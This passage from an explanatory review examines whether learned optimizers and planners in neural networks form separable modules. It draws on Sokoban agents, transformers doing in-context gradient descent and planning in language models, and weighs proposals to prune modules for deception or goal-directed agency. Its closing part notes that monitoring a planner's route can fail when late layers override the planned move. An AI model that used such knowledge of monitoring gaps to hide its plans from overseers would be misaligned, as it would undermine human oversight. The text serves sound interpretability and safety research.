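The path channels make up 59 of the network's 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a set of channels had stored from the previous step, while letting them respond to the current image. Erasing the path channels' memory lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the difference is not due only to the number of channels erased.

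This lesion is selective, but it doesn't isolate a small planning module. The path channels are 61 percent of the network's channels and span all three layers. The agent also has only one task, so there is no separate ability that the lesion could leave intact.

The planner was not hidden in rotated directions either. Changing the box channels directly redirected the agent in 86.3 percent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 percent in the earlier study, which used directions from a classifier. For the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2 percent with the channels and 20.7 percent with the classifier directions.

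The network also reuses its planning weights, but its design forces it to. Convolution applies the same weights at every square, and recurrence applies them at every time step. This result therefore doesn't contradict the weak reuse that Csordás and colleagues found in ordinary networks.

The main experiments in these chess and Sokoban studies do not measure n-cut or Q. The Sokoban network would be a good place to try them, since researchers already know which channels hold the plan. If clustering its weights did not group those channels together, that would be direct evidence that structural measures can miss a planner.

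### Optimization across the layers of a transformer

A transformer can get better at a task while reading a single input, without any change to its weights. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studied this in networks trained to continue sequences of vectors. In the simplest sequences, each vector sᵢ₊₁ was the previous vector sᵢ multiplied by an unknown matrix, with noise added in some cases. To predict well, the network has to estimate the matrix from the vectors so far.

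The researchers proposed that the network fits its own estimate, Φ, by reducing the error

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖².

If Φ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η predicts that the item after the current one, sₜ, will be

η Σ sᵢ₊₁(sᵢ · sₜ).

A simplified attention layer can calculate exactly this sum. It compares the current item with each earlier item, weights the item that followed each earlier one by the match, and adds up the results. For the sequence 1, 2, 4 and a step size of 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 4) = 8, which is the correct next item.

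Trained single-layer networks matched this calculation almost exactly. In networks with seven standard attention layers, the early layers joined each item to the one before it, and later layers gradually improved the prediction. The seven-layer networks' overall performance closely matched that of seven steps of a related optimization algorithm.

von Oswald and colleagues also replaced one attention layer at a time with a simpler, linear version trained to imitate it. When the items had enough dimensions, this made little difference from the second layer onward, as their theory predicts. The test supports their account of what the layers compute, but it isn't a removal test, and their main analysis doesn't use a modularity score. The optimizer extends through almost the whole network, so there may be no boundary for a clustering algorithm to find.

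Each layer also has its own weights, so even if several layers perform the same kind of step, they are separate copies rather than one reused part. The mesa-objective is to predict the sequence well, and Taufeeque and colleagues argue that such a process isn't agentic. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that learned optimization must occupy a compact module.

### Planning in language models

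Researchers have recently found plans for particular words in language models, but not a general planner. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) examined the internals of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word caused the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

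In one test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". If the next noun is "accountant", the article before it should be "an". Only the largest of the five models reliably produced "an" when it was correct. That model had features for the planned word, and switching them off made "an" less likely. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, strengthening such features on failed examples made the correct "an" much more likely, so those models had a rudimentary form of the same mechanism.

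These features seem to represent the word in any context, whether or not the model is planning to say it. Removing the features for "accountant" would therefore damage the model's handling of that word without affecting its plans for other words. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

The location of a plan can also change during the computation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, of the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B had a planning site that demonstrably affected its output. Around layer 30, the influence moved from the last word of a line to the line break. These planning sites are positions in the text, so finding one does not identify a group of neurons that does the planning.

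Neither study shows a model comparing alternatives against an internal objective, so neither establishes mesa-optimization. Search can also happen outside a single pass through the network. Sandmann and colleagues note that a reasoning model can guide a search through possible chains of thought. The network helps choose each step, and the written text holds the intermediate results. Clustering the weights would not reveal such a search.

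### Inferring an optimizer from modularity

Weak modularity is poor evidence that a network contains no optimizer. The in-context optimizers are spread across layers. Saha and colleagues also found double dissociations between subspaces, which show that functions can be separable even when no set of neurons is separable.

A tightly connected group of neurons might barely affect a whole-network score such as the n-cut. Suppose a network has 12 clusters of equal volume, and only 10 percent of one cluster's weight leads outside it. If the other 11 have no structure among themselves, the n-cut is about 10.1, compared with 11 for a completely unstructured network. A search for one suspicious part should therefore examine each cluster's own score, though it may still miss small parts.

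A clean module is equally poor evidence of an optimizer. A part that converts written digits into quantities could be cohesive, have a narrow interface, be necessary only for arithmetic and be used in every sum, all without performing any search. The four properties in the table concern whether a part is separable. To show that it optimizes, researchers also need evidence of alternatives, a way of scoring them and a process that selects among them. In the Sokoban network, researchers found that evidence by studying the path channels and the weights between them.

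### The safety argument from modularity

Some safety researchers have proposed removing dangerous modules from trained networks, which they call module pruning. Their argument starts from the brain, which has specialized regions. If trained networks have them too, and if their structural modules have distinct functions, people could look for modules responsible for goal-directed agency or deception and set their weights to zero. Proponents expect this to be easier than reading a network's specific thoughts, because it requires only a rough idea of what each module does.

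Pruning would probably damage useful abilities too, so the proposal includes further training to restore them. For example, developers could train a language model on the open internet, remove the neurons most responsible for offensive content, and continue training on more trustworthy text. A more speculative version would train agents to misbehave in limited ways, in the hope that the misbehavior forms a removable module. Proponents concede that the evidence linking structure to function is mixed and that advanced systems may not have modules for the traits that matter.

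Critics question the comparison with brains. Nearby neurons in a brain can communicate faster and with fewer resources than distant ones, which encourages local modules, but the units in a fully connected layer have no distances between them. Others reply that modularity is common in large systems shaped by local optimization, including living things. The experiments of Clune and colleagues support the critics on this point, because the modules in them depended on a penalty for connections.

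A fall in n-cut from about 11 to 8 is a real change, but with 12 clusters, two thirds of a typical cluster's edge weight would still connect it to other clusters. Cutting out such a cluster would therefore disturb much of the network.

Module pruning should work best for traits that the network's remaining tasks don't require. A model that continues training on clean text gets little reward for relearning offensive content. Search is harder to prune, because training is likely to produce it where it helps. The Sokoban agent solved far fewer levels without the stored plans in its path channels, and further training on the same game would reward it for rebuilding them. Backups, like the spare subnetworks in the double-addition networks, also make pruning harder.

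Monitoring a planner, unlike removing it, doesn't require the planner to be separable. In the Sokoban agent, people can read much of the intended route from the path channels before the agent moves. Relying on such a reading is risky, though, because the late layers of the chess network sometimes replace the move that its look-ahead supports.
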